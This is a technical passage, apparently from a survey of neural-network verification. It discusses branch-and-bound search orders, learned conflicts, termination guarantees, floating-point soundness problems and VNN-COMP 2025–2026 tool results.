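A hard problem can leave a verifier with thousands of open subproblems, and the search order determines which one it splits next. If the property is true, the verifier has to split every subproblem whose bound is not positive and can prune all the others. It therefore builds the same search tree in any order, as long as the bound and the split of each subproblem depend only on that subproblem. If the property is false, the run ends at the first counterexample, and a good order may reach one after exploring only a small part of the tree.

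Order matters more in a search for the exact minimum, where finding a low value early lets the procedure prune more of the tree.

### Three orders on one small tree

Suppose a network has four unstable ReLUs, and the original problem has a lower bound of −2. The table shows each subproblem that the verifier must split and the bounds of its two children:

| Subproblem | Children and their lower bounds |
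|---|---|
| Original | A: −0.8, B: −1.5 |
| A | C: −0.5, D: 0.4 |
| B | E: −1.2, F: −0.6 |
| C | G: −0.2, H: 0.3 |
| E | I: 0.1, J: 0.2 |
| F | K: 0.3, L: 0.5 |
| G | M: 0.1, N: 0.6 |

Breadth-first search splits the subproblem that has waited longest. Depth-first search finishes one branch before starting another. Worst-bound-first search splits the subproblem with the lowest bound. With these bounds the property is true, and every order computes 15 bounds.

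Now change one leaf so that the property is false. Either J has a bound of −0.7 and contains a counterexample that the verifier finds when it tests an input there, or the same happens at N with a bound of −0.1. The number of bounds computed then depends on the order:

| Order | Property true | Counterexample in J | Counterexample in N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| Depth-first | 15 | 13 | 9 |
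| Worst-bound-first | 15 | 7 | 15 |

Worst-bound-first goes straight to J because B and E have low bounds. But a low bound may also come from a loose relaxation, and then it leads the search away from the counterexample, as it does for N. Depth-first happens to start on the side that contains N. It also needs the least memory because it stores at most one unexplored sibling per level, while breadth-first may have to store a million subproblems at depth 20. Switching from breadth-first to depth-first search likewise helped nnenum's exact mode only on false properties.

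Verifiers that run on a GPU take a batch of open subproblems at a time, because bounding a single one would leave most of the processor idle. In the small tree, a batch size of three is enough to split every open subproblem in each round. The verifier then computes 13 bounds to find J, while worst-bound-first computes seven. But both need four passes, even if worst-bound-first bounds both children of a split together. The order therefore affects a GPU verifier only when the open list is longer than a batch.

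### Ranking subproblems by their chance of holding a counterexample

Two tools from 2025 choose the order specifically to find counterexamples. ABONN comes from Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, and Oliva from *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. Both give a subproblem with a negative lower bound L the score

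λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · L/L_min,

where depth is the number of splits made so far, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, L_min is the lowest bound and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The depth counts because each split removes some relaxation error, so a bound that is still negative after many splits is more likely to reflect a real violation. With λ = 0 the order is worst-bound-first, and with λ = 1 the deepest subproblem comes first. Both tools use λ = ½ by default.

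In the small tree, A has a score of ½·¼ + ½·0.4 = 0.325 and F has ½·½ + ½·0.3 = 0.4, so F comes before A although its bound is higher. In a large network, depth counts for much less, and the order is close to worst-bound-first. On the Base classifier, with 3,172 ReLUs, 30 additional splits raise the score by about 0.005, as much as lowering the bound by 1% of L_min. When Oliva ran with different values of λ on 25 problems, its average speedup over breadth-first search stayed between 3.4 and 4.7 and was highest at λ = ½.

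Oliva's greedy version always splits the subproblem with the highest score. If the score is misleading, it can spend the whole run in the wrong part of the tree. A second version reduces this risk by adapting simulated annealing, an optimisation method that starts with many random moves and gradually makes fewer. It walks down from the root, and at each level it either takes the child whose branch has the higher score or picks one of the two at random. The probability of a random pick is e^(−d/T), where d is the difference between the two scores and T is a temperature that starts at 1 and falls by 1% with every split. For d = 0.1, the search takes the lower-scoring branch about 45% of the time at the start and 6.5% of the time after 300 splits.

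ABONN uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. It also walks down from the root, but adds a bonus for neglected branches to each child's score:

0.2 · √(2·ln(n) / n_child),

where n is the number of subproblems explored below the current one and n_child the number in the child's branch. If n is 100 and the two branches have 90 and 9 subproblems, the bonuses are 0.06 and 0.20. ABONN then enters the smaller branch unless its score is more than 0.14 lower.

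#### Results for true and false properties

Oliva's main test compared it with a breadth-first verifier that used the same bounds and the same rule for choosing ReLUs, so the difference comes from the order. All runs used eight processor cores and a limit of 1,000 seconds. The table gives the number of problems solved and the median speedup of the greedy version:

| Network | Problems | Breadth-first | Greedy | Annealing | Median speedup |
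|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers | 100 | 96 | 95 | 99 | 1.0 |
| Digits, 4 layers | 78 | 65 | 67 | 53 | 1.1 |
| Photographs, Base | 173 | 42 | 154 | 159 | 6.9 |
| Photographs, Wide | 196 | 40 | 131 | 112 | 3.0 |
| Photographs, Deep | 143 | 33 | 92 | 87 | 2.8 |

The largest speedup was 81-fold, but on one problem the greedy version took about 50 times as long as breadth-first search. ABONN's results on 552 problems were also mixed. It solved 106 of 115 Base problems, while breadth-first search solved 27. On the digit networks, it solved slightly fewer problems than breadth-first search.

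As expected, most of the gain came from false properties. In median time, Oliva refuted them about 2.5 times as fast as breadth-first search on the Base network and three times as fast on the Deep one, while true properties took about as long with either method. Nearly all of the 112 additional Base problems that the greedy version solved must therefore be false. The selection of problems probably favoured false properties. For each image, it started with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, which are large enough to make many properties false, and accepted the first size for which breadth-first search needed at least one split.

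ABONN also proved true properties of the Deep network faster, although changing the order of search should not speed up such proofs. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that the ReLU-selection rule chose better under their order. This is possible only if the rule's choice depends on more than the current subproblem. They left the question to future work.

Oliva's lead over other tools is less certain. In its own tests, it solved far more photograph problems than α,β-CROWN, on a machine with no GPU listed. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, ran both tools on 500 problems for the same five networks. Oliva refuted 44 properties and proved 284, while α,β-CROWN refuted seven and proved 364. Oliva's order thus helped it find counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN solved more problems overall.

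### Pruning without a positive bound

To speed up the proof of a true property, a verifier has to change the tree itself. One way is to prune a subproblem for reasons other than its own positive bound. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, built the verifier NeuralSAT around this idea. It combines a SAT solver's search with linear programs and bound propagation. Their example network, written as a margin function, is

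f(x) = 1 + ReLU(1 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1),

with x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between −2 and 2. The first bound on f is −1, so NeuralSAT splits the second ReLU. If it is inactive, f is at least 1, and the positive bound prunes the subproblem.

If the second ReLU is active, x1 + x2 is at least 1. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 cannot be negative, and the input of the first ReLU is at least 0.5. NeuralSAT therefore fixes the first ReLU as active and never creates a subproblem for its inactive phase. With both phases known, f = 3 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, which is at least 0.5. In a deeper tree, every ReLU fixed this way saves a split in each branch below. Checking all ReLUs for fixed phases added about 4% to the running time on average.

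A verifier can also prune a combination of phases that no input produces. NeuralSAT detects such combinations with a linear program, and β-CROWN detects them through its multipliers. All these checks use only the subproblem and the splits that led to it, whereas learned conflicts carry information from one part of the tree to another.

#### How NeuralSAT learns a conflict

A conflict is a set of phases that no counterexample can have. The verifier stores it as a clause, a rule that at least one of these phases must be different. Suppose NeuralSAT has the following rules about five ReLUs, all of which hold at any counterexample:

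- If ReLU 1 is active, ReLU 2 is active.
- If ReLU 1 is active and ReLU 5 is inactive, ReLU 3 is active.
- If ReLU 2 is active, ReLU 4 is active.
- ReLUs 3 and 4 are not both active.

The verifier made ReLU 5 inactive in its third split and has just made ReLU 1 active in its sixth. The rules now force ReLUs 2, 3 and 4 to be active, which contradicts the last rule. To find the cause, NeuralSAT works backwards. ReLU 3 is active because of ReLUs 1 and 5. ReLU 4 is active because of ReLU 2, which is active because of ReLU 1. The contradiction therefore needs only two of the six splits, and the new clause is

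ReLU 1 is inactive or ReLU 5 is active.

NeuralSAT returns to the third split, where ReLU 5 is still inactive, and the clause immediately forces ReLU 1 to be inactive. The other four splits did not contribute to the contradiction, so the clause is valid whatever phases those ReLUs take. It rules out a quarter of all phase combinations, and NeuralSAT found it without computing any new bounds.

A clause must be reduced to the cause of the failure, because one that lists every split on a failed path, like an unshortened cut in BICCOS, cannot prune anything else in the same tree. The phase-fixing lemmas from lookahead, however, do not require a known failed path.

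#### Reading the cause from a proof

When a subproblem fails because of its bound, there may be no chain of rules to trace back. *DeepCDCL* shortens such a failed path by solving more linear programs in a separate thread. *PICID* instead reads the cause from the proof that the linear constraints contradict each other. Its example network has two ReLUs and the output

ReLU(2·x2 + x3) − ReLU(x1 − x2),

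with all inputs between 0 and 1. The verifier looks for an output of −2 or less. Suppose it has made both ReLUs active. The subtracted ReLU then equals x1 − x2, and the other is never below its input 2·x2 + x3. The output is therefore at least 3·x2 + x3 − x1, which is at least −1. This proof uses the active phase of the subtracted ReLU but not that of the other, since a ReLU's output is at least its input in either phase. The learned clause is simply that the subtracted ReLU is inactive, and it applies in both branches of the other one.

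On four benchmarks, PICID took less than half as long as Marabou on true properties, and in the best case a fifth as long. On false ones, its average times ranged from about a third of Marabou's to 1.5 times Marabou's. For handwritten digits, PICID proved 209 properties and refuted 25, while Marabou proved 165 and refuted 36. Oliva, by contrast, gained more on false properties. This difference makes sense because learned clauses can shrink the tree of a true property, but a new search order cannot. PICID also adds a SAT solver to Marabou and changes its rule for choosing splits, however, so clause learning may explain only part of PICID's gains.

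#### Restarts and reuse

NeuralSAT also restarts its search after 300 subproblems or 50 seconds, up to three times. It discards its splits, keeps the learned clauses and chooses the ReLUs in a different order, so an unlucky choice near the root doesn't affect the whole run. Duong and colleagues tested this on 60 robustness problems for classifiers of colour photographs, after removing problems that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB could solve within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT solved 58 problems with restarts and 38 without. The median number of splits chosen by the search was 9% lower with restarts.

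This experiment does not show how much clause learning contributes, because both versions learned clauses. Duong and colleagues argue that restarts would achieve little without clauses, but they did not test this. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 problems without learning conflicts. Duong and colleagues also note that a clause with 16 phases in a network of 62,464 ReLUs rules out 2^62,448 combinations, but an ordinary positive bound after 16 splits rules out just as many, so the number is little evidence of how much work a clause saves.

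Restarts also work poorly with large batches, because a conflict found in one subproblem comes too late to help the others in the same batch. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, NeuralSAT later gained a parallel search.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* is a cleaner test because it compares Marabou with and without reused conflicts. Reuse is sound whenever the new input region lies inside the old one, because a set of phases with no counterexample in the larger region has none in the smaller one. For example, a search for the largest ε at which a classifier is robust can apply conflicts learned at ε = 0.02 to a later query at 0.01, but not to one at 0.03. On 1,000 images of handwritten digits, reuse cut the average time of this search from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of completed searches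 from 160 to 185. When Marabou checked Lyapunov conditions for a spacecraft by repeatedly splitting the input region, passing conflicts on to the smaller regions reduced the average time from 84 to 44 seconds.

### Skipping subproblems along a path

The proof in a completed tree uses only the positive bounds. In the small tree, the eight subproblems with positive bounds cover the whole input region, and the verifier computed the seven negative bounds only to find out where it could stop splitting. Ren and colleagues save some of this work by making several ReLU splits at once and bounding only the resulting subproblem. If its bound is positive, the program searches backwards for the point at which the bound first became positive. It then adds to the open list the branches it passed on the way.

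The faster of their two methods estimates this point from the bounds already known. If the bound is −2 at the root and −1.5 after five splits, a straight line through these values reaches 0 after 20 splits, so the program tries that depth next. This works because a split seldom lowers the bound. In α,β-CROWN's trees, the bound stayed the same or rose in 97% to almost 100% of steps from parent to child. When a split does lower the bound, the program may waste time, but the proof remains sound because the final subproblems still cover the whole region.

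Compared with α,β-CROWN, this method reduced the average time by 17% to 29%, depending on the network, although in the worst case it took 17% longer. A simpler method that tries depths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on saved only about 4% on most networks. Ren and colleagues choose all the ReLUs for a jump from a single round of scores, so the later splits may be worse than if the ReLUs were scored again after each split. The savings do not depend on the search order and, unlike those from a better order, also apply to true properties.

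### Stopping at a counterexample

A search order can help with false properties only if the verifier can detect a counterexample when the search gets close to one. To check for one, Oliva and ABONN evaluate the network at the minimiser of each relaxation, the input at which the relaxed problem reaches its lowest value. The bound computation already produces this input, so the check takes only one evaluation of the network.

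If the constant in the running example were 1.9 instead of 2.25, the relaxed minimum would be −0.6 at (1, 1). The network's true value there would be −0.1, so the verifier could report a counterexample before the first split. Planet, by contrast, would continue until every ReLU had a phase. With bound propagation, the minimiser may violate the splits of its own subproblem, but any input in the original region at which f is not positive still refutes the property.

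NeuralSAT first looks for a counterexample with an attack based on random sampling, then with one that follows the gradient, and begins branching only if both fail or run out of time. On the five benchmarks in its evaluation, it refuted all 136 properties known to be false, three more than α,β-CROWN. The published counts do not separate counterexamples found by the attacks from those found by the search.

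An initial attack reduces the benefit of a good search order because it finds the easiest counterexamples before the search begins. Neither Oliva nor ABONN starts with an attack, so their speedups over breadth-first search may be smaller in a verifier that does. A good order still matters after an attack. In Oliva's tests, NeuralSAT ran a random attack first and solved only 70 of the 173 Base problems, compared with 154 for greedy Oliva.

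## What a finished or interrupted run proves

A better search order can shorten a run, but it cannot guarantee that the run ends. Whether it ends depends on how the verifier splits the problem and on what its bounds can detect.

### Why ReLU splitting ends

Let k be the number of ReLUs that are unstable on the whole input region. Each split fixes the phase of one of them, and a ReLU that is stable on the whole region stays stable in every part of it, so no path in the search tree has more than k splits. The tree therefore has at most 2^k leaves and 2^(k+1) − 1 subproblems. At a leaf with every phase fixed, f is linear and the splits are linear inequalities on the inputs, so a linear program finds the exact minimum of f. If the minimum is positive, the verifier discards the leaf. Otherwise, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

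The argument fails if the verifier's bound is not exact at such a leaf. In the running example, interval arithmetic still gives −0.75 when both ReLUs are active, although the true minimum there is 0.25. No ReLU is left to split, so the run cannot make further progress. The argument also fails if the verifier cannot detect that a leaf contains no inputs. Plain bound propagation has this problem, as in the earlier network with two identical ReLUs.

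Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN avoids both problems. It relaxes no ReLU at a leaf, so the bound there depends only on the multipliers β, not on the slopes α or the intermediate bounds. The bound is concave in β, so every local maximum is global. Gradient ascent with suitable step sizes therefore converges to the best bound, which equals the minimum of the linear program.

If the leaf contains no inputs, the bound can grow without limit. This happened with the contradictory splits x + 0.5 ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, whose multipliers added 0.5·β to f. It cannot happen in a leaf that contains an input, because a valid bound never exceeds the value of f at that input.

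A fixed number of ascent steps may be too few. Wang and colleagues used 20 steps. Their step size for β starts at 0.05 and shrinks by 2% each time, so a β that starts at 0 reaches only about 0.8. In the example, β must exceed 2 if the bound starts at −1. For the completeness proof, they therefore choose the step sizes by a line search, which tries several sizes and keeps a good one.

They add that most real runs finish or time out before any subproblem has all its phases fixed. The guarantee is mainly theoretical because the number of leaves can be enormous. The digit classifier of Tjeng and colleagues has 121 unstable ReLUs on average, and that many ReLUs allow up to 2.7·10^36 leaves.

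### When input splitting ends

Input splitting has no limit on the number of splits, because a verifier can always halve a box again. As with ReluVal, a run still ends if the minimum of f is negative, or if the minimum is positive and the error of the bound shrinks to zero with the size of the box.

In both cases, the verifier must keep splitting every dimension that contributes to the error. The sensitivity rule for neural controllers may not do this.

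The search order must also not postpone any box forever. Suppose f touches 0 at x = ⅓ and is negative only between 0.95 and 1. A depth-first search that always tries the left part of the interval first may keep halving boxes around ⅓ and never return to the right end. Breadth-first search avoids this.

If the minimum is exactly 0, even a fair order may not help. Take

f(x) = ReLU(3x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 3x), for x between 0 and 1.

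The function f(x) = |3x − 1| is 0 only at x = ⅓. Interval arithmetic gives a positive lower bound on every interval that excludes ⅓ and a lower bound of 0 on every interval that contains it. The verifier therefore discards one half after each split and keeps the other. It tests the midpoints ½, ¼, ⅜ and so on, where f is ½, ¼ and ⅛. These values approach 0 but never reach it, so the run neither proves the property nor finds the counterexample.

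ReLU splitting solves this problem immediately. If the first ReLU is active, the linear program minimises 3x − 1 subject to 3x − 1 ≥ 0 and returns a minimum of 0 at x = ⅓. A minimum of exactly 0 would be a coincidence in most trained networks, but some problems have one by construction, such as a Lyapunov condition at the target state.

### What a tolerance changes

The usual remedy is to stop when the lowest value found and the global lower bound differ by at most a small number δ. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the run above stops after 19 halvings, when the lower bound is 0 and the lowest value found is about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷.

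A run with a tolerance δ ends if the error of the bound shrinks to zero, whatever the minimum of f is. If the lowest value found is 0 or less, the verifier has a counterexample. If that value is positive, the lower bound is above −δ, so the run has proved that f stays above −δ, which is slightly weaker than the original property.

The general algorithm of Bunel and colleagues returns the lowest value of f it has found, so a positive result proves that f is positive only if the lower bound is also positive. If the algorithm returns 0.0000004 and the lower bound is −0.0000005, for example, the minimum could have either sign.

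To get a strict guarantee, one can subtract 2δ from f before the run. The verifier then either proves that f is greater than δ everywhere or finds an input at which f is at most 2δ. Such an input might not violate the property, but it shows that the margin is small.

A tolerance can also apply to the size of the boxes. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot) describes JET, a solver that stops cutting a box when its width reaches 10⁻⁶. If JET still can't tell whether the box contains a counterexample, it labels the box "unknown". In the example, one unknown box around ⅓ would remain. This kind of tolerance shows where any remaining counterexample must be, whereas a tolerance on the value of f limits how badly the property can fail.

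### Smooth activations

For smooth activations such as the sigmoid, fixing finitely many cases does not make the network linear. Cutting a sigmoid's input range at 0 leaves two curved pieces. Each further halving reduces a chord's error to about a quarter, but never to zero. GenBaB (2025), which Kaulen and colleagues list as α,β-CROWN's method for general nonlinear functions, extends branch and bound to such networks. The count of 2^k leaves no longer applies, and Wang and colleagues consider completeness difficult to guarantee. As with input splitting, a run can still prove any property that holds with a positive margin if the cuts make all relaxation errors arbitrarily small.

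### Stopping before the end

An interrupted run also proves something, because the global lower bound is valid at every moment and the lowest value of f found so far is an upper bound on the minimum. The table follows both through the running example when the verifier splits the first ReLU first:

| Progress | Subproblems and their lower bounds | Global lower bound | Lowest value found |
|---|---|---|---|
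| Before any split | whole box: −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 at (1, 1) |
| First ReLU split | active: −0.25; inactive: 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 at (1, 1) |
| Second ReLU split in the active part | both active: 0.25; only the first active: 0.25; first inactive: 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 at (1, 1) |

If the run stops after the first split, it has proved that the minimum lies between −0.25 and 0.25. This interval is no narrower than before the split, because the worst subproblem has the same lower bound as before. But the run has also proved that f is at least 1.25 wherever x1 + x2 ≤ 0, which is half of the box. After the second split, the lower and upper bounds meet and give the exact minimum.

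Only splitting the subproblem with the lowest bound can raise the global lower bound. Worst-bound-first search therefore suits a run that is likely to time out. Depth-first search may leave the global bound at its initial value until almost the end, even after proving the property on most of the region.

If a child's new bound is looser than its parent's, the verifier can keep the parent's, so the global bound never has to fall.

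A verifier may assume f ≤ 0 or add cuts from subproblems it has already proved. Both exclude only inputs where f is positive, so a negative global lower bound found this way, such as −0.1, still holds on the entire region.

### β-CROWN with a short time limit

Wang and colleagues used early stopping to turn β-CROWN into an incomplete verifier. They compared it with PRIMA, which uses constraints on several ReLUs but does not branch, on 1,000 images per network. The last column gives the share of images that the network classified correctly and an attack failed to refute, which is an upper limit on what any verifier could prove. Each of the other cells gives the share proved robust and the average time:

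| Network | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 neurons | 51.0%; 159 s | 69.9%; 102 s | 84.2% |
| Digits, small convolutional | 59.8%; 42 s | 72.7%; 7.0 s | 73.2% |
| Photographs, large convolutional | 48.3%; 176 s | 51.6%; 15 s | 55.0% |
| Photographs, residual | 24.8%; 1.7 s | 24.8%; 1.6 s | 24.8% |

On the first network, 14.3% of the images remained undecided. A mixed-integer solver used most of the time budget there to tighten the intermediate bounds, so branching alone does not explain the gain over PRIMA. On the two convolutional networks, β-CROWN ran without the solver and still verified more images than PRIMA in much less time.

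The effect of branching is clearer on the digit classifier for which optimised bound propagation without splits proved only 14% of 200 images. With splits and multipliers, β-CROWN proved 70.5%, close to the upper limit of 76.5%, in an average of 21 seconds. It still proved 66% when Wang and colleagues switched the multipliers off, so most of the improvement came from splitting. SDP-FO, a verifier with a tighter but much slower relaxation, proved 43.4% according to its published results and took more than 20 hours per image.

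These percentages count only proofs completed within the time limit, so they leave out the bounds from unfinished runs. A separate test compared the bounds on 100 images for each of two networks. After three minutes, β-CROWN's lower bound was tighter than SDP-FO's on every image, although SDP-FO took almost three hours on average.

### Rounding errors

All these guarantees assume exact real arithmetic, but both the verifier and the network normally use floating-point numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so a single operation can introduce a relative error of about 6·10⁻⁸. The errors also depend on the order of operations, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can give different results. Two programs that run the same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs, and a proof for one may not hold for the other.

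#### A complete verifier's wrong verdicts

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this difference into wrong verdicts from MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They started from images that the verifier had proved robust and proceeded in three steps:

1. They darkened the image until the verifier could only just prove robustness.
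2. They used the verifier to find an allowed change that brought the margin as close to zero as possible.
3. They added random changes of up to 2·10⁻⁷ per pixel, staying inside the input region, until rounding errors made the network choose another class.

The experiment tested 32 images from each of two data sets on five implementations of the network's convolutional layers. In 82 of the 320 cases, it found a counterexample that MIPVerify had ruled out. The implementation with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

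The test targeted margins near zero, so it does not show that a quarter of ordinary verdicts are wrong. Looser verifiers are somewhat protected from this error because they rarely prove a property that holds by such a small margin. CROWN proved the property for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones. Looseness no longer protects a verifier if an attacker can choose the network's weights. Jia and Rinard built a network that CROWN verified as robust, then found counterexamples in all five implementations.

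#### Exact verifiers and inexact networks

A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can still issue a false certificate if the network itself rounds. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a certifier that uses exact fractions and bounds how fast the network's outputs can change. On three normally trained image classifiers, an attack found no false certificates for test images at the usual perturbation sizes, because most margins were far larger than the rounding errors.

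Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding destroys much of the signal. The modified network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of the approved images. After similar changes to a classifier of colour photographs, Murray found counterexamples for 370 images, or 7.9% of those approved.

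#### Possible remedies

Proving robustness for a slightly larger ε, or requiring a slightly larger margin, gives some protection in ordinary cases. Jia and Rinard warn that this does not guarantee safety, because an attacker can scale the network so that the errors exceed any fixed allowance.

A safer method rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, as ReluVal does, and also allows for the network's own rounding. This is not yet standard. In Kaulen and colleagues' competition report, the PyRAT team describes its verifier as sound for floating-point arithmetic. Tsao and Talbot object that PyRAT's GPU version is not, because the software library it uses can't control the direction of rounding. They also report wrong verdicts from several current verifiers.

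Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on 912 such tasks. In its basic configuration, ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750 tasks. CBMC gave 371 correct verdicts and 121 wrong ones.

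False counterexamples are easier to catch than false proofs, because anyone can run the input through the deployed network. Checking a proof requires new bounds for all the final subproblems. β-CROWN's multipliers could make this faster, because every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound. A separate program could reuse the β values from the search and recompute the bounds once with safe rounding. It would also have to recompute the intermediate bounds safely and allow for rounding in the network itself.

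## Competition tools of 2025 and 2026 compared part by part

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, requires every team to describe its tool, which makes it possible to check whether most current verifiers are branch and bound. Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the descriptions of the remaining seven tools, which competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

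Here, a tool fits the procedure if it computes sound bounds on subproblems, discards those that the bounds settle, and splits the rest. The table combines the teams' descriptions with details from some of the tools' own papers. A dash marks a part that the descriptions leave out.

| Tool | Bound | Splits | Branching score | Search order | Conflicts or cuts | Claims completeness | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
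| α,β-CROWN | linear bound propagation | inputs, ReLUs, other nonlinear functions | k-FSB by default for ReLUs | stack, in batches, for inputs | cuts | – | yes |
| NeuralSAT | bound propagation, linear programs | ReLUs | – | restarts | learned conflicts | – | yes |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | inputs or ReLUs | ReCIPH for inputs | – | – | for ReLU networks | yes |
| CORA | zonotopes | inputs and neurons together | – | – | shrinks the region to possible counterexamples | – | yes |
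| nnenum | zonotopes, star sets, linear bounds | ReLUs | none, fixed layer order | depth first in exact mode | – | for ReLU networks | yes |
| NNV | star sets | ReLUs, in exact mode | none, fixed layer order | layer by layer | – | – | partly |
| SobolBox | no sound bound | none | – | – | – | no | no |

Five of the seven tools fit the branch-and-bound description. NNV is one of the two that do not. It first tries two relaxations of the whole problem, one tighter than the other. If both fail, it switches to exact enumeration where this is feasible, without using bounds to prune it. NNV also has a mode based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

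SobolBox samples inputs, then uses local optimisation to push the most extreme outputs further. If the range of outputs it finds contains no violation, it reports the property as true. That range can be narrower than the true range, and these answers are unsound, according to the tool's description. Since SobolBox is not a complete verifier, it is not a counterexample to a claim about complete verifiers.

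Only the descriptions of α,β-CROWN and PyRAT use the term "branch and bound". The NeuralSAT team calls its tool an SMT solver, and the CORA and nnenum teams call theirs reachability tools. We therefore have to judge from their parts whether the term fits these three.

### The new tools of 2026

All seven tools returned in July 2026, and six new ones joined them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* gives no branching score for any of the newcomers:

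| Tool | Bound | Splits | Other parts | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vibecheck | bound propagation with optimised slopes, zonotopes, star sets | branch and bound on a GPU | mixed-integer programs | yes |
| Bright | bound propagation on a GPU | branch and bound with exchangeable rules | passes some subproblems to a mixed-integer solver | yes |
| ACT | bounds for batches of subproblems | branch and bound | Monte Carlo tree search, several splits at once | yes |
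| Agate | interval arithmetic | inputs | attack in parallel | yes |
| n2v | star sets, zonotopes, intervals | ReLUs, in exact mode | attack, probabilistic mode | partly |
| SuperSimple | CROWN, then optimised slopes | none | attack | no |

In total, nine of the thirteen tools fit the branch-and-bound description fully, and NNV and its successor n2v fit it in part. SobolBox and SuperSimple do not fit, but neither is meant to be complete. SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal baseline that reports "unknown" if its bounds fail. Nine of the eleven tools with a complete mode therefore fit fully, so "most" is accurate for this group.

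However, the entrants are not a random sample of verifiers. Marabou did not take part in either year, and some of the tools are related. One research group entered both nnenum and vibecheck, and another entered both NNV and n2v.

### Splits on small inputs and on images

PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones, which agrees with the earlier experiments. α,β-CROWN supports both modes, and CORA splits inputs and neurons at the same time. The next table gives the number of true properties that selected tools proved in 2026:

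| Tool | ACAS Xu, 5 inputs | CIFAR-100, 3,072 inputs | TinyImageNet, 9,408 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 127 | 139 |
| vibecheck | 139 | 125 | 139 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 104 | 100 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 88 | 75 |
| nnenum | 139 | not entered | not entered |
| CORA | 137 | 0 | 0 |
| Bright | 133 | 89 | 104 |
| Agate | 85 | not entered | not entered |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 0 | 0 |

The kind of split no longer determines the result on ACAS Xu. nnenum, which splits only ReLUs, and PyRAT, which gives priority to input splits on small networks, both proved all 139 true properties.

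The results agree with the earlier finding that input splitting does poorly on image networks, but they don't isolate its effect. All 254 properties that Agate proved in the regular track come from benchmarks with at most 100 inputs, and it proved none on image classifiers. But Agate also relies on interval arithmetic, and it proved nothing on several other benchmarks with six inputs or fewer. CORA and PyRAT both compute bounds with zonotopes, but only PyRAT, which splits on ReLUs, proved properties on the two large image benchmarks. Other differences between the tools may also have contributed.

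Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of how much splitting adds, because both use the same bounding library but SuperSimple never splits. SuperSimple proved 54 ACAS Xu properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 of 121, so splitting was hardly needed. It proved none on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but those results are less informative because the benchmark designers had removed the problems that CROWN alone could prove, and SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU.

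### Did different designs win?

A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each incorrect one. The organisers then scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first or tied for first on 14 of the 16 regular benchmarks and 8 of the 9 extended ones. In 2026, it did so on 27 of 30 benchmarks.

Most of the exceptions are weak evidence about design. In 2025, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so the two tools contradict each other on at least 19. When Kaulen and colleagues accepted counterexamples with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, they counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong, and its score on this benchmark fell from 100 to 0. With the same change, PyRAT lost its first place on MetaRoom, a benchmark of images from a moving camera. NNV still won Yolo, an object-detection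 benchmark, but has no result there in 2026.

In 2026, ACT proved all 200 vision transformer problems, and α,β-CROWN proved 123. This is the widest margin of the three exceptions, but the benchmark contains almost no problems with known counterexamples, so a wrong proof would probably go unnoticed. The organisers counted ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect. The other two exceptions went to vibecheck, which belongs to the same family of designs as α,β-CROWN. One was TinyImageNet, where vibecheck led by a single problem. The other was a benchmark with hidden counterexamples, where α,β-CROWN solved more problems but lost points for one incorrect answer.

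Penalties also affected the overall ranking. In 2026, NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 problems in a benchmark of sentence classifiers but scored 0 on it because 86 answers counted as incorrect. Without that penalty, it would have finished third instead of fourth, just ahead of PyRAT.

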